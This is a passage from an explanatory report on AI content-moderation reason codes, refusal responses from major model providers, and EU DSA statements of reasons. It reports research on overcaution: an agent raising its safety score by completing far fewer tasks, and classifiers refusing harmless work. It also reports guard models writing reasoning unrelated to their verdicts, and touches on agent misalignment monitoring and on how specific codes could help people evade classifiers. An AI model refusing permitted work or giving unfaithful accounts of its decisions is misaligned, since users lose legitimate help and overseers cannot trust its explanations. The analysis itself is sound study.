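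On SBIC.v2, false positives rose from two posts to five out of 27, a large change in percentage but only three more posts. The policy alone had mostly missed implied prejudice, so LEDGER added rules to catch it, and these also flagged harmless posts. When the researchers allowed no increase in false positives during training, false positives in the test still doubled to four, and macro-F1 ended slightly below that of the policy alone. On this dataset, at least, the method did not catch more prejudice without also flagging more harmless posts.

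In one comparison with a simpler method, the strong model looked only at the errors and wrote a flat list of rules, with no order and no exclusions. On HateXplain this list fixed 89 errors, more than LEDGER did, but it caused 96 new ones, so accuracy fell. A rule written to correct one mistake can easily change the result for similar cases that were right before. The comparison doesn't show how much the order alone contributes, because the flat list also lacked exclusions and nobody had checked it against cases that were already classified correctly.

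In another comparison, the strong model did see such cases and rewrote the entire list in each round. Rewriting reached a macro-F1 of 67.1 on HateXplain, against 68.4 for LEDGER, a difference well within the margin of error for 500 test posts. It also caused fewer regressions than LEDGER (27 against 37). LEDGER's advantages are fewer subgroup false positives (16.8% against 27.7%) and a cited rule for 99.6% of the answers.

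LEDGER's rounds of locking and repair also did not improve the headline HateXplain result, because the first set of rules scored best in validation. They raised macro-F1 from 60.5 to 65.4 with a smaller training set and added about two points on contracts. Of the ten rules behind the headline result, only S2.B1 met the standard for locking. It fixed 19 training errors and caused three.

Rule S1.B4 in the same list is more troubling because it arguably narrows the policy without changing the official text. It downgrades harsh complaints and stereotypes about migrants and other groups from hate speech to offensive, unless the post calls for violence, uses severe racial slurs or dehumanises the group. But the policy defines hate speech to include content that "demeans" people for being immigrants or refugees, which a stereotype can do. During training, the model cited the rule 63 times and was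 wrong in 33 of those cases. The rule still had a net gain of 8 because the model had done worse on these posts with the policy alone.

A playbook written for one model can work on others. The HateXplain rules, learned with one of Google's small models, also raised macro-F1 by 6.6 points on another Google model and by 15.0 points on a Chinese model, without adjustment. However, the evidence so far is limited to English text, and training needed labels for the protected groups. The rule citations are also the model's own account of what it did.

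### How well models follow a whole policy

LEDGER's playbooks have 10 or 11 rules. Real policies can be much longer, and their rules refer to one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this harder case, built from 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules. The model being tested reads a conversation and a policy, then has to name every rule that the chatbot in the conversation broke.

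The benchmark has three levels. Policies at the lowest level have about 16 rules that don't affect one another. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. Policies at the highest level use an invented legal framework with its own vocabulary, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training about areas such as privacy law.

In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. A rule forbids the chatbot from supplying a database design for this purpose. An exception allows this if the user says a boss is pushing for it, but the chatbot must warn that someone has to verify the boss's authority independently.

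The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

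Exact matching is a strict test. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in about half of cases and all 29 in about a third. GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is roughly what the longer list alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to exceptions and conditions. That must be largely right for gpt-oss-safeguard, because its fall to 2.0% is far too steep for the longer list to explain.

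A service often doesn't need to know exactly which rules an answer broke. If the chatbot broke six rules and the model finds five, the service will probably block the answer anyway. The missing rule matters more to someone who later wants to know why the answer was blocked.

When the models made mistakes on separate rules, they often reacted to a word without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. In policies with exceptions, a common error was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In the invented service, a model making this error might allow the message from the man driving his friend to their boss because it begins as a report of someone else's threat.

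The table's last row is the most useful for designing such a system. gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the model judged one rule at a time, with the related exceptions and conditions already set out next to that rule. Someone first has to work out which rules affect one another, which is what a fixed precedence records. A company is therefore better off doing this part of the work in advance than leaving it to the model.

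These scores have some weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three of them voted on the correct answers. Human experts checked only samples of those answers. In the start-up example, the chatbot says that claims of authority "need verification" before it supplies the design. The benchmark counts this as a violation because the warning is too weak, but a careful reader could disagree. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well trained people do on the same task. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test, which would probably score higher.

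Judging every rule separately, with written reasoning each time, takes longer. *ADAGUARD* (Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the bank Capital One that gives a verdict on each policy but writes out its reasoning only where it predicts difficulty. On policies that were not in its training data, it reached an F1 score of 88.2%, the same as with reasoning on every policy and slightly above the 86.6% it scored with none. Across all the benchmarks, an answer took 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.6 for full reasoning and 2.6 for none.

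Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, and made a right verdict wrong in about 17%. This design also leaves auditors with no explanation for supposedly easy cases. Rad and colleagues generated both the training and the test policies artificially, so it is unknown how the model would handle policies from a live service.

### Explicit rules and judgement

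Explicit rules are useful because people can examine and test them. Staff can run V-1 on a few hundred messages from people who report threats and count how many it helps and how many real threats it lets through. The man who wrote about Friday could argue that V-2 should have an exclusion for wage disputes. He would find it much harder to argue with a general impression that his message "seemed threatening".

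The standard objection is that no list of rules can cover every case. LEDGER's results support this. Even with the playbook, the model disagreed with the human labels on nearly a third of HateXplain posts. Adding more rules may not solve this, because each new rule can conflict with existing ones, and SafePyramid suggests that models have more trouble with longer lists. Publishing very precise rules also helps people word threats so that they narrowly avoid breaking them.

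Explicit rules still require judgement. Someone has to decide whether swearing is "playful affection", in the words of S2.B1, or whether a user who reports a threat supports it. LEDGER also treats human labels on posts as the correct answers, so its rules reflect the labellers' judgement, including any blind spots. Badhe and Tiwari want experts and affected groups to review a playbook before anyone uses it.

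I think the objection is a good reason not to let rules decide every case, but a weak reason not to write rules at all. A service can write rules for the clear cases and send the rest to a person, as V-2 does with its middle band of scores. If reviewers keep allowing messages from people with wage claims, staff can draft an exclusion for those messages, test it on stored messages and give it an identifier. The test cases should include the threat from the user who is owed wages and means to hurt his boss.

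## What a reason code is and what it leaves out

The invented service stored the reason code THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR for the message about Friday. Because reason codes come from a fixed list, staff can count how often each reason occurs, and software can act on a code without interpreting a sentence. Each code needs a written definition, or two reviewers will use it for different cases.

People easily mistake several other things for reason codes. The examples below show each one for the message about Friday, assuming the service tells the user about the review.

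| Item | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.72 | The classifier's confidence that the text is a threat |
| Harm category | Threats of violence | The kind of harm |
| Rule identifier | V-2 | The mapping rule that fired |
| Reason code | THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR | The ground for sending the message to a person |
| Technical code | HTTP 200 | The server handled the request without a fault |
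| Free-text explanation | "A person will look at your message because it may contain a threat." | The ground, in words for the user |

The harm category can't replace the reason code, because the same category can lead to opposite decisions. The message from the woman whose ex threatened her is also about a threat of violence, but the service answers it under V-1, perhaps with the code THREAT_REPORTED. The rule identifier is a closer substitute, but it means nothing to someone who doesn't have the text of the rule. The score of 0.72 is informative only together with the threshold and the classifier that produced it.

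Even THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR is slightly misleading, because nothing in V-2 examines the user's intent. The rule fired because the score was between 0.6 and 0.9, and a message with obvious intent could also score in that range. Until a person has read the message, THREAT_SCORE_IN_REVIEW_BAND would be more accurate.

Technical codes are supposed to cover problems other than policy violations. OpenAI's general list includes codes for a wrong API key, a spent budget and an overloaded server. In practice, technical and policy grounds get mixed up. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer posted an error with the code invalid_prompt and the type invalid_request_error, which looks like a formatting mistake. Only the accompanying message showed that OpenAI had flagged the prompt as a possible policy violation.

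OpenAI's status page entry *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records that invalid_prompt errors became more frequent for almost an hour and a half on 29 July. It gives no cause. A developer who received the code that night couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI objected to the prompt or had a fault in its own systems.

### Claude's refusal response

Several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, have classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the developer then receives a response with HTTP status 200, the same status as for a successful answer. One field gives "refusal" as the reason generation stopped, and another holds the details. Monitoring software that only counts errors will miss these refusals. In a batch job, where a developer submits many requests together, a refused request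 is marked "succeeded".

The details include a category, which works as the reason code. There are five categories, and they also affect the bill.

| Category | Ground | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
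| reasoning_extraction | A request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Any other area of the usage policy | No |

The frontier_llm category is based on a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, so a "refusal" may not be about safety in the usual sense. The last category, general_harms, covers harms that don't fit the other categories. If one of these classifiers had stopped the message about Friday, the category would presumably have been general_harms, and a request to write a fake news site could get the same code.

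Some refusals fit none of the five categories, so their category is null, or empty. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so developers shouldn't expect a later update to fill it in. Since general_harms already covers the rest of the usage policy, it is unclear what such a refusal could be based on.

The response also contains an explanation in plain English. Anthropic's sample reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", which gives no more detail than the category "cyber". Anthropic warns that the wording may change, so developers may display it, but their software shouldn't extract information from it.

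When a fallback model answers after a refusal, the response names that model and includes a handover block listing both models and the category of the refusal. A separate list records every attempt and its token counts. Together these document a single exchange fairly well, but for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the second model. The responses to those messages have no handover block, since no model refused them. An auditor who examines only one of these later responses can see that a substitute model wrote it, but has to go back to the original refusal to learn why.

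Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges in the three categories where it measured few false positives, and it may change the list as it gathers more data. The list is therefore a rough public signal of how much Anthropic trusts each classifier. It presumably sees more mistaken refusals in cyber than in bio.

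But Anthropic publishes no false positive rates with the list, and a low volume does not imply a low rate. If the frontier_llm classifier declined 60 requests a day and 50 of them were harmless, it would be a terrible classifier despite the tiny volume. When a refusal comes in the middle of an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already streamed, whatever the category. This includes a biologist whose harmless question is refused by the bio classifier.

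The documented refusal fields don't include a policy version, a clause, a score or a classifier version. The developer can work out from the date which usage policy was in force, and the response has an ID that presumably lets Anthropic find its log entry. But someone who receives general_harms still has to guess which part of the policy the classifier was enforcing.

### Codes from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

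OpenAI has separate codes for particular safeguards. *Cybersecurity checks* describes cyber_policy, which developers can receive when they use models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. The code normally means that suspicious activity has passed certain thresholds and OpenAI has suspended access. For organisations with zero data retention, whose requests OpenAI doesn't keep, it can also mean that OpenAI has blocked a single request. Developers at these organisations can't tell from the code alone whether to reword a request or appeal against a suspension.

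OpenAI also monitors whether AI agents interpret their users' instructions properly, for example when an agent is about to delete data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives the code for a stopped request as misalignment_policy_violation, with the HTTP status 403. Although the code's name contains "violation", the document warns that a flag does not establish that the user violated a policy or that the agent disobeyed. A count of these codes is therefore a count of suspected violations.

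A developer can retrieve an alert about such a case. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four types of alert: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and "other". The alert also has a "reason" field, but OpenAI derives its text from the type. In the sample, the type is `potentially_unintended_data_access` and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access."

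When a filter blocks something in Google's developer API, Google returns an HTTP 400 error with one of four codes: safety, jailbreak, prohibited_content or blocklist. The code "safety" can refer to the user's input or to the model's answer. For the enterprise API, Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists eight reasons for blocking a prompt and 17 reasons a model stopped writing. The 17 include both policy reasons and ordinary ones, such as reaching the maximum length. Among the reasons for blocking a prompt, OTHER can refer to the prompt's language or to "other harmful content". A harmless question in an unsupported language and a harmful one in English could therefore get the same code.

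The enterprise API is much more informative when an adjustable filter blocks an answer. It returns ratings for every harm category and marks the one that caused the block. In a sample response from Google, dangerous content has a probability score of 0.954 and a severity score of 0.434, and is the only category marked. The response also includes the model version, which identifies the filter as well because Google doesn't update the adjustable filters of a model it has already released. An auditor therefore doesn't have to worry that Google retrained one of these filters without changing the label.

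Microsoft returns an HTTP 400 error with a description of the rule that triggered it. The error code is content_filter, and the details list the harm categories, their severity and whether the filter acted on them.

If each company had blocked the message about Friday, the developer would probably have received something like this:

| Service | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | HTTP 200, "refusal", general_harms |
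| OpenAI | invalid_prompt, since the cybersecurity and agent codes don't fit |
| Google, developer API | HTTP 400, safety |
| Google, enterprise API | SAFETY, with harassment marked and scored |
| Microsoft | HTTP 400, content_filter, violence at medium severity |

For these responses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document no field that names a policy version or a clause.

A developer may also have to handle two sets of codes for one model. Google hosts Claude models and scans the images in requests to them for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives the resulting code as PROHIBITED_CONTENT in one sample and PROHIBTED_CONTENT, without the second I, in another. This is probably a typo in the documentation, but if it isn't, software that looks for the correct spelling will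 miss some blocks.

### Whether codes should be vague

Some of this vagueness may be deliberate. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the people a service blocks want to get past the check and will try again.
2. A specific code tells them what the check detected.
3. With that knowledge, they need fewer attempts to find a request that passes.
4. The harm they then do outweighs what honest users lose through vague codes.

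If all four premises hold, the service should keep its codes vague.

The first premise is clearly true, and it is why Anthropic charges for some refusals. Whether the second is true depends on what the code describes. A man who has written a threat learns very little from the code "threat". He would learn more from the exact score, because he could reword the message and see whether the score fell. Most of the danger comes from revealing what triggered the classifier. An honest user who wants to object mainly needs to know the ground for the refusal.

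The third premise is true but limited, because people can still learn, though more slowly, from seeing whether a request passed. Charging for refusals or suspending accounts limits the number of attempts more directly. The fourth premise depends on the harm. A single successful request for help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so there is a good case for telling blocked users very little. That case is harder to make when someone sends a chatbot an angry message about a former boss.

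The main objection to vague codes is that honest users can't correct or contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains about a warning received while building ordinary business software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer appealed and explained the whole project. By the developer's account, OpenAI's response didn't identify which prompt triggered the warning, which part of the policy applied or what to avoid in future.

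This is one person's account, and it doesn't prove that the warning was a mistake. But OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to flag some legitimate work, and Anthropic says that harmless work can trigger four of its five categories. A developer who gets such a warning for harmless work can only guess what to change.

Companies have sometimes been more open, even about very dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* described for developers the kinds of harmless content that tended to set off its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People trying to evade the filters could read it too, but Anthropic evidently thought that helping honest developers was worth the risk.

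A compromise is to give the user a coarse code and keep a detailed one internally. The invented service could show the user THREAT_UNDER_REVIEW and internally store THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR, rule V-2 and the score of 0.72. The user would learn enough to explain that he is owed wages, but not how close he came to the threshold. The EU's standard category codes for platforms' decisions could be a model for the public codes. OpenAI may already work this way, since it calls the "reason" in its alerts a "customer-safe description", but it doesn't publish any internal list.

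This compromise seems sensible if the company meets two conditions. It has to use a fixed table to convert internal codes to public ones, so that staff can't choose a more convenient public reason. It also has to show the internal code to whoever handles an appeal. Otherwise the extra detail helps only the company.

### When a model writes its own reason

When a table assigns the reason code, the code's relation to the decision is clear because the same row produces both. The relation is less clear when a model reads a policy and writes out its reasoning, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what led to the decision, but a model may reach a verdict one way and then write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it. The rules that models cite under LEDGER may be unfaithful in the same way.

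Sometimes the reason and the verdict disagree. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that a guard model (a safety classifier built from a language model) may identify a danger in its reasoning and then label the text safe, or argue that a request is harmless and then label it unsafe. They therefore check whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. Their training method raised a mid-sized model's average consistency score on user prompts from about 8 to 9.4, apparently out of 10.

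Consistency between reasoning and verdict is useful, but it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the verdict. A guard that produced its verdict first and then a matching justification would get a perfect consistency score. The training method may encourage this, because the model that wrote the example explanations was given the correct verdicts first. Wang, Chu and colleagues also trained the guard's internal activity to link reasoning and verdict more closely, which added about half a point to its F1 score on prompts.

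A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) had a guard model write its reasoning several times for each input. The majority verdict differed from the original in only 5.08% of cases. Na also trained a simple probe to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict was set before it wrote the reasoning.

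The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who reasons well will also reach the same conclusion twice. A better test would be to give the guard reasoning that supports the opposite verdict and see whether it follows. The probe is better evidence, although it shows only that the verdict was already readable early. Na's training experiment supports the same conclusion: a small model trained to reason first had an F1 score of 81.35, and the same model trained to give only the label had 81.42. Na expects reasoning to matter more for policies with several steps, so the result may not hold for long policies with many exceptions.

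Reasoning may also make the scores less useful. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless texts to be flagged, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard's scores clustering near 0 and 1. The invented service would have trouble using such scores for rule V-2, because few messages would fall in the middle band that goes to reviewers.

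*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a related kind of text, a guard's prediction of what an agent's next action will lead to, which is passed to the agent. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant content raised the agent's safety score by 3.46 points but lowered its task completion score by 10.49 points. With inverted predictions, the safety score was 90.1 but the completion score was only 13.7. An agent can evidently become safer by getting less done, so a better safety score does not prove that the content of an explanation was useful.

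In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers find the explanations acceptable. Their guard reasons in internal numbers, and a separate small model writes an explanation only when an auditor wants one. For the largest guard, another language model judged 87.73% of the explanations acceptable. People checked 386 explanations and agreed with that judge on 94.8% of them.

However, when the explaining model saw only the conversation and nothing of the guard's internal state, 83.75% of its explanations were still acceptable. This was almost as good as with access to that state, so acceptability must mostly measure whether an explanation is plausible. Liu and colleagues state that useful explanations do not establish causal faithfulness, and include an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision.

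More accurate guards don't necessarily give better reasons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied guards that check images as well as text in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*. The guards' explanations often described things that weren't in the image or misjudged whether something in it was dangerous. Neither higher accuracy nor a larger model reliably reduced these errors.

Short quotations may be easier to test than paragraphs of reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that existing reasoning guards generally lack an analysis of faithfulness, and presents ARBITER, a reasoning guard that also points to phrases as evidence. Suppose a guard gives "on Friday" as its evidence for a threat. Staff can delete the phrase and run the message again. If the verdict stays the same, the phrase probably didn't decide the case, although another phrase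 might have been enough on its own. Until a guard has passed tests like this, a service should store the guard's written reasoning in a separate field, labelled as the model's own account, and let the mapping rule set the reason code.

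## What makes a reason code useful for audit

A reason code that comes from a mapping rule has a known origin, but it can still be useless. Suppose the invented service filed 95% of its decisions under OTHER, the residual code for cases that no specific code fits. An auditor would learn almost nothing from the codes, even if every one followed correctly from a rule. Keeping OTHER rare is one of six tests for a list of reason codes. The table shows how the invented service could fail each test.

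| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Codes don't overlap | The list has both THREAT and VIOLENT_LANGUAGE, and two reviewers choose differently for the same message |
| The residual code is rare | Reviewers pick OTHER for a third of all cases because it comes first in the menu |
| Meanings stay the same, or the list has versions | From May, THREAT also covers threats of self-harm, and the count doubles although users behave as before |
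| The code leads to a clause of the policy | THREAT could refer to the clause on violence or the one on harassment |
| The record shows whether a person or a machine decided | The service marks automatic blocks as "reviewed" because someone checks a sample every month |
| Other records can confirm the code | The log has 900 blocks for threats in June, but the public report has 4,000 |

Model providers publish too little about their codes for outsiders to run most of these tests. Online platforms in the EU publish much more, because the law requires them to file their decisions under a common list.

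### The EU's database of statements of reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If a service removes a video, makes a post harder to find or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a statement of reasons. According to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automation. It must also name the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it and tell the user how to contest the decision. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but the law doesn't define how specific that is.

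Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send every statement, with personal data removed, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread their users' content to the public. In early September 2026, the Commission counted 3.80 billion statements filed by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, up from 3.10 billion in July.

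Each statement has 35 attributes, which platforms fill in with free text or values from fixed lists. The compulsory category is the closest thing to a reason code. Ranucci and colleagues count 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harm, such as scams or self-harm. The other three are residual: "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", "type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier" and "not captured by any high-level category". The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the documentation for platforms that file automatically, lists only 16, omitting the last of these.

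Platforms can also add a keyword, such as "phishing" or "suicide". The keywords have their own catch-all, KEYWORD_OTHER, whose meaning depends on the category. In a code list from the trading platform eToro (2025), it is code 1c under animal welfare and covers everything in that category except animal harm and unlawful sales of animals. A count of KEYWORD_OTHER across all categories would mix unrelated cases.

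The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers to a page that maps the data fields to Article 17. Kaushal and colleagues compared the fields with the article and found that they matched well, except that no field records how the user can contest the decision. They also found that most fields were optional, compulsory only under certain conditions, or unclear in status, which gave platforms a lot of freedom over how much to disclose.

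### Overlapping categories

Suppose the invented service had to file the message about Friday in this database. "Violence" is the obvious category, but "cyber violence" and "illegal or harmful speech" are also defensible. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" would also be accurate, because the service's terms forbid threats. Ranucci and colleagues point out that anything that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also breaks the terms. A company can therefore truthfully choose either the specific category or the residual one.

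The keywords add to the confusion. Those under "other violation" include nudity, adult sexual material and age-specific restrictions, although there is a separate category for the protection of minors. "Cyber violence against women" is part of "cyber violence". A written order of precedence, like the one for mapping rules, would settle many of these cases. One option is for platforms to use the narrowest category that fits and choose "other violation" only when no other category does.

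Ranucci and colleagues also tested how well the categories fit the platforms' own rules. They split 447 English documents from the 31 services in their study into passages of up to 8,000 characters. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assigned categories to each passage and quoted the supporting text. Of its 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) were to "other violation", which was the most common category and the only one that appeared for all 31 services. The model often assigned it together with a specific category, including 352 times with scams, although a residual category should apply only when no specific one does. The other two residual categories received only 31 and five assignments.

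These figures are weak evidence. One researcher without legal training labelled 75 passages to check the model, without seeing its answers. The researcher agreed with fewer than a third of the model's labels for the specific categories (precision 0.298) and with only 12% of its "other violation" labels. With a single annotator, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model's errors, the annotator's errors or unclear categories. The study also covers written rules, not decisions. The overlap in the published keywords is much better evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the list.

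Some categories also fit certain services badly. In the paper's table, unsafe products account for 20.5% of the specific categories assigned to shopping sites' rules and 0.4% of those assigned to adult sites' rules. (The abstract gives 17.5% and 0.2%, with no explanation of the difference.) Wikipedia's rules matched only two of the 14 specific categories. The list also has no category for rules that don't concern a harm, so a platform that removes a shop for failing to verify its identity more or less has to use a residual category.

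Ranucci and colleagues therefore suggest another required field to record the kind of rule, such as harm, commercial, procedural or eligibility. Model providers could use this field too. For instance, Claude's refusal category for help with competing AI models enforces a commercial restriction.

### What the 99.8% figure measures

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements in the database from ten days in November 2023 and found that platforms based 99.8% of their decisions on their own terms and 0.2% on the law. Ranucci and colleagues mistakenly credit them with finding that over 99.8% of statements cite the main residual category.

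The 99.8% figure comes from a different field, the decision ground, whose only two values are illegal content and content incompatible with the terms. A platform that removes a fake investment offer under its terms would give "incompatible" as the ground but could still file the case under "scams and/or fraud". The figure therefore doesn't show that platforms avoid the specific categories. The category "other violation" didn't have that name until July 2025.

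The same caution applies to a newer figure, which also concerns the ground for decisions and not their category. Agence Europe reports the Commission's finding that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

The recorded ground is so lopsided towards companies' terms partly because companies check content against those terms first. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 says that it evaluates content under the law only if the content passes a review under its terms and policies and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. All the moderation OpenAI undertook on its own initiative that year therefore rested on its terms. Because this procedure largely fixes the value of the field in advance, the field reveals little about how much of the content was also illegal. The database has an optional field for content that is both illegal and against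 a company's terms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that Snapchat was the only one of eight large social media platforms to use this optional field systematically in the second half of 2025, marking 28.9% of its terms-based statements.

The Commission's overview ranks the residual category, "other violation", first by frequency, ahead of unsafe products and consumer information, but gives no percentages. The category is clearly not rare, but the 99.8% figure can't be used as its share.

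The list of categories also changed on 1 July 2025, which complicates any comparison over time. The Commission replaced "scope of platform service" with "other violation" and dropped "pornography or sexualized content". Adult sexual material is now a keyword under "other violation". Pornography was Pinterest's most common category in the database's first months. If Pinterest now files the same pictures under "other violation", that residual category will grow even though Pinterest's removals haven't changed.

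The Commission handled this change well in one respect, by publishing a table of old and new labels and keeping earlier statements under the old list, so an auditor can see where the break is. Snapchat's statements had a different problem, with the meaning of a label. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined the first 100 days and found a few hundred Snapchat statements that named a "trusted flagger" as the source. Under the DSA, a trusted flagger is an organisation that a national authority has approved to report illegal content, and no authority had approved any at the time. Snapchat ran an internal programme with the same name.

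### How much information a code carries

The cost of overusing one code can be calculated. Information theory measures in bits how much a code tells someone who knew only how often each code occurs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average for a list of codes is

information per decision = sum over all codes of p × log₂(1/p)

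where p is the share of decisions that get the code. If a platform uses 17 codes equally often, each has a share of 1/17, and the average is log₂(17), or about 4.1 bits. This is the maximum for a list of that length.

If 99% of decisions get the same code and the remaining 1% are spread evenly over the other 16, the common code contributes 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits. Each rare code has a share of 0.000625, and together they contribute 0.01 × log₂(1,600), or about 0.106 bits. The total is roughly 0.12 bits, about 1/34 of the maximum, so in practice the list of 17 codes is almost as uninformative as a list with one.

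The 99% here is an assumption, as nobody has published the real share. For comparison, the labels that GPT-4.1 gave to the platforms' rules work out at about 3.5 bits, even with 21.4% of them in the main residual category. A residual of that size does limited damage by itself if the other codes are in regular use. (The labels were often wrong, so the 3.5 bits describes their spread and not their quality.)

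About 83% of YouTube's early statements had a keyword, but it was always "other", so an auditor learned nothing from it. YouTube explained that it hadn't finished mapping its own categories to the EU's keywords.

The list of codes should keep a residual code, such as OTHER. New kinds of abuse will appear before anyone has written a code for them, and a reviewer without a residual code would have to choose a false one. The residual code is most useful with a short note. If the invented service's reviewers file 40 cases under OTHER in a month and 25 of the notes mention threats in cloned voices, the list should get a new code for those threats.

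### From the code to the clause

Article 17 requires a platform that relies on its terms to refer to the contractual ground. The database has a compulsory text field for this, but some platforms' entries give very little information. In Kaushal and colleagues' sample, every Facebook statement based on its terms cited the same "sections 3.2". Amazon cited a single section of its seller agreement in 72.7% of such cases. Platforms can also add a link to the law or terms they relied on, but they left this field empty 99.9% of the time.

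The description of the facts is often no better. Google Shopping used the same template in 99.5% of its statements, explaining that it takes account of factors such as product data and website quality. Instagram and Facebook used only two texts between them, one for content and one for accounts. AliExpress, by contrast, might tell a seller that a particular product's brand name was wrong, which the seller could fix the same day.

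None of the 35 attributes holds a policy version. An outsider can try to work out the version from the date of the decision and the Commission's archive of terms and conditions, but this works only if the statement makes clear which document and clause the platform applied. A reference to "Sections 3.2" at least gives the outsider something to search for, unlike a bare "other violation".

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An acceptable reason might be that the applicant's income is too low for the loan. The lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say only that the applicant failed to reach the required credit score. The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered.

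"Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" would fail the lending standard because it amounts to citing the company's own policies. The code THREAT_SCORE_IN_REVIEW_BAND would also fail. It accurately describes why rule V-2 fired, but the user learns from it only that his message scored too high. To meet the standard, the invented service would have to add what raised the score, perhaps that he named a person and a day.

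Specific reasons are harder to give for text decisions than for loan decisions. A traditional credit model uses a limited number of named inputs, such as income or missed payments, and the lender can calculate which of them lowered the applicant's score the most. A text classifier works with words in context, and its developers may not know why it scored a text at 0.72. Still, the ban on giving "you didn't reach our score" as a reason seems easy to copy. A service could meet it by having each reviewer who confirms a block name the words that mattered.

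### Checking codes against other records

The strongest test of a code is to compare it with a record the company made for another purpose. Large platforms in the EU must also publish transparency reports with total numbers of moderation decisions. The statements in the database describe the same decisions one by one, so the totals should roughly agree. The European Commission has made this comparison easier by giving both the same categories and keywords.

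Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci did this for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from eight social media platforms. The table shows how many actions the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, according to each source.

| Platform | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
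| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Facebook's numbers are close enough that a difference in counting could explain the gap. The other gaps are harder to explain. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million statements as responses to users' notices of illegal content, but its own report lists only 2,961 such actions. It may have put ordinary user reports under different codes in the two places. That can't fully explain the mismatch, because Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements in total, while its report lists 19.79 million actions.

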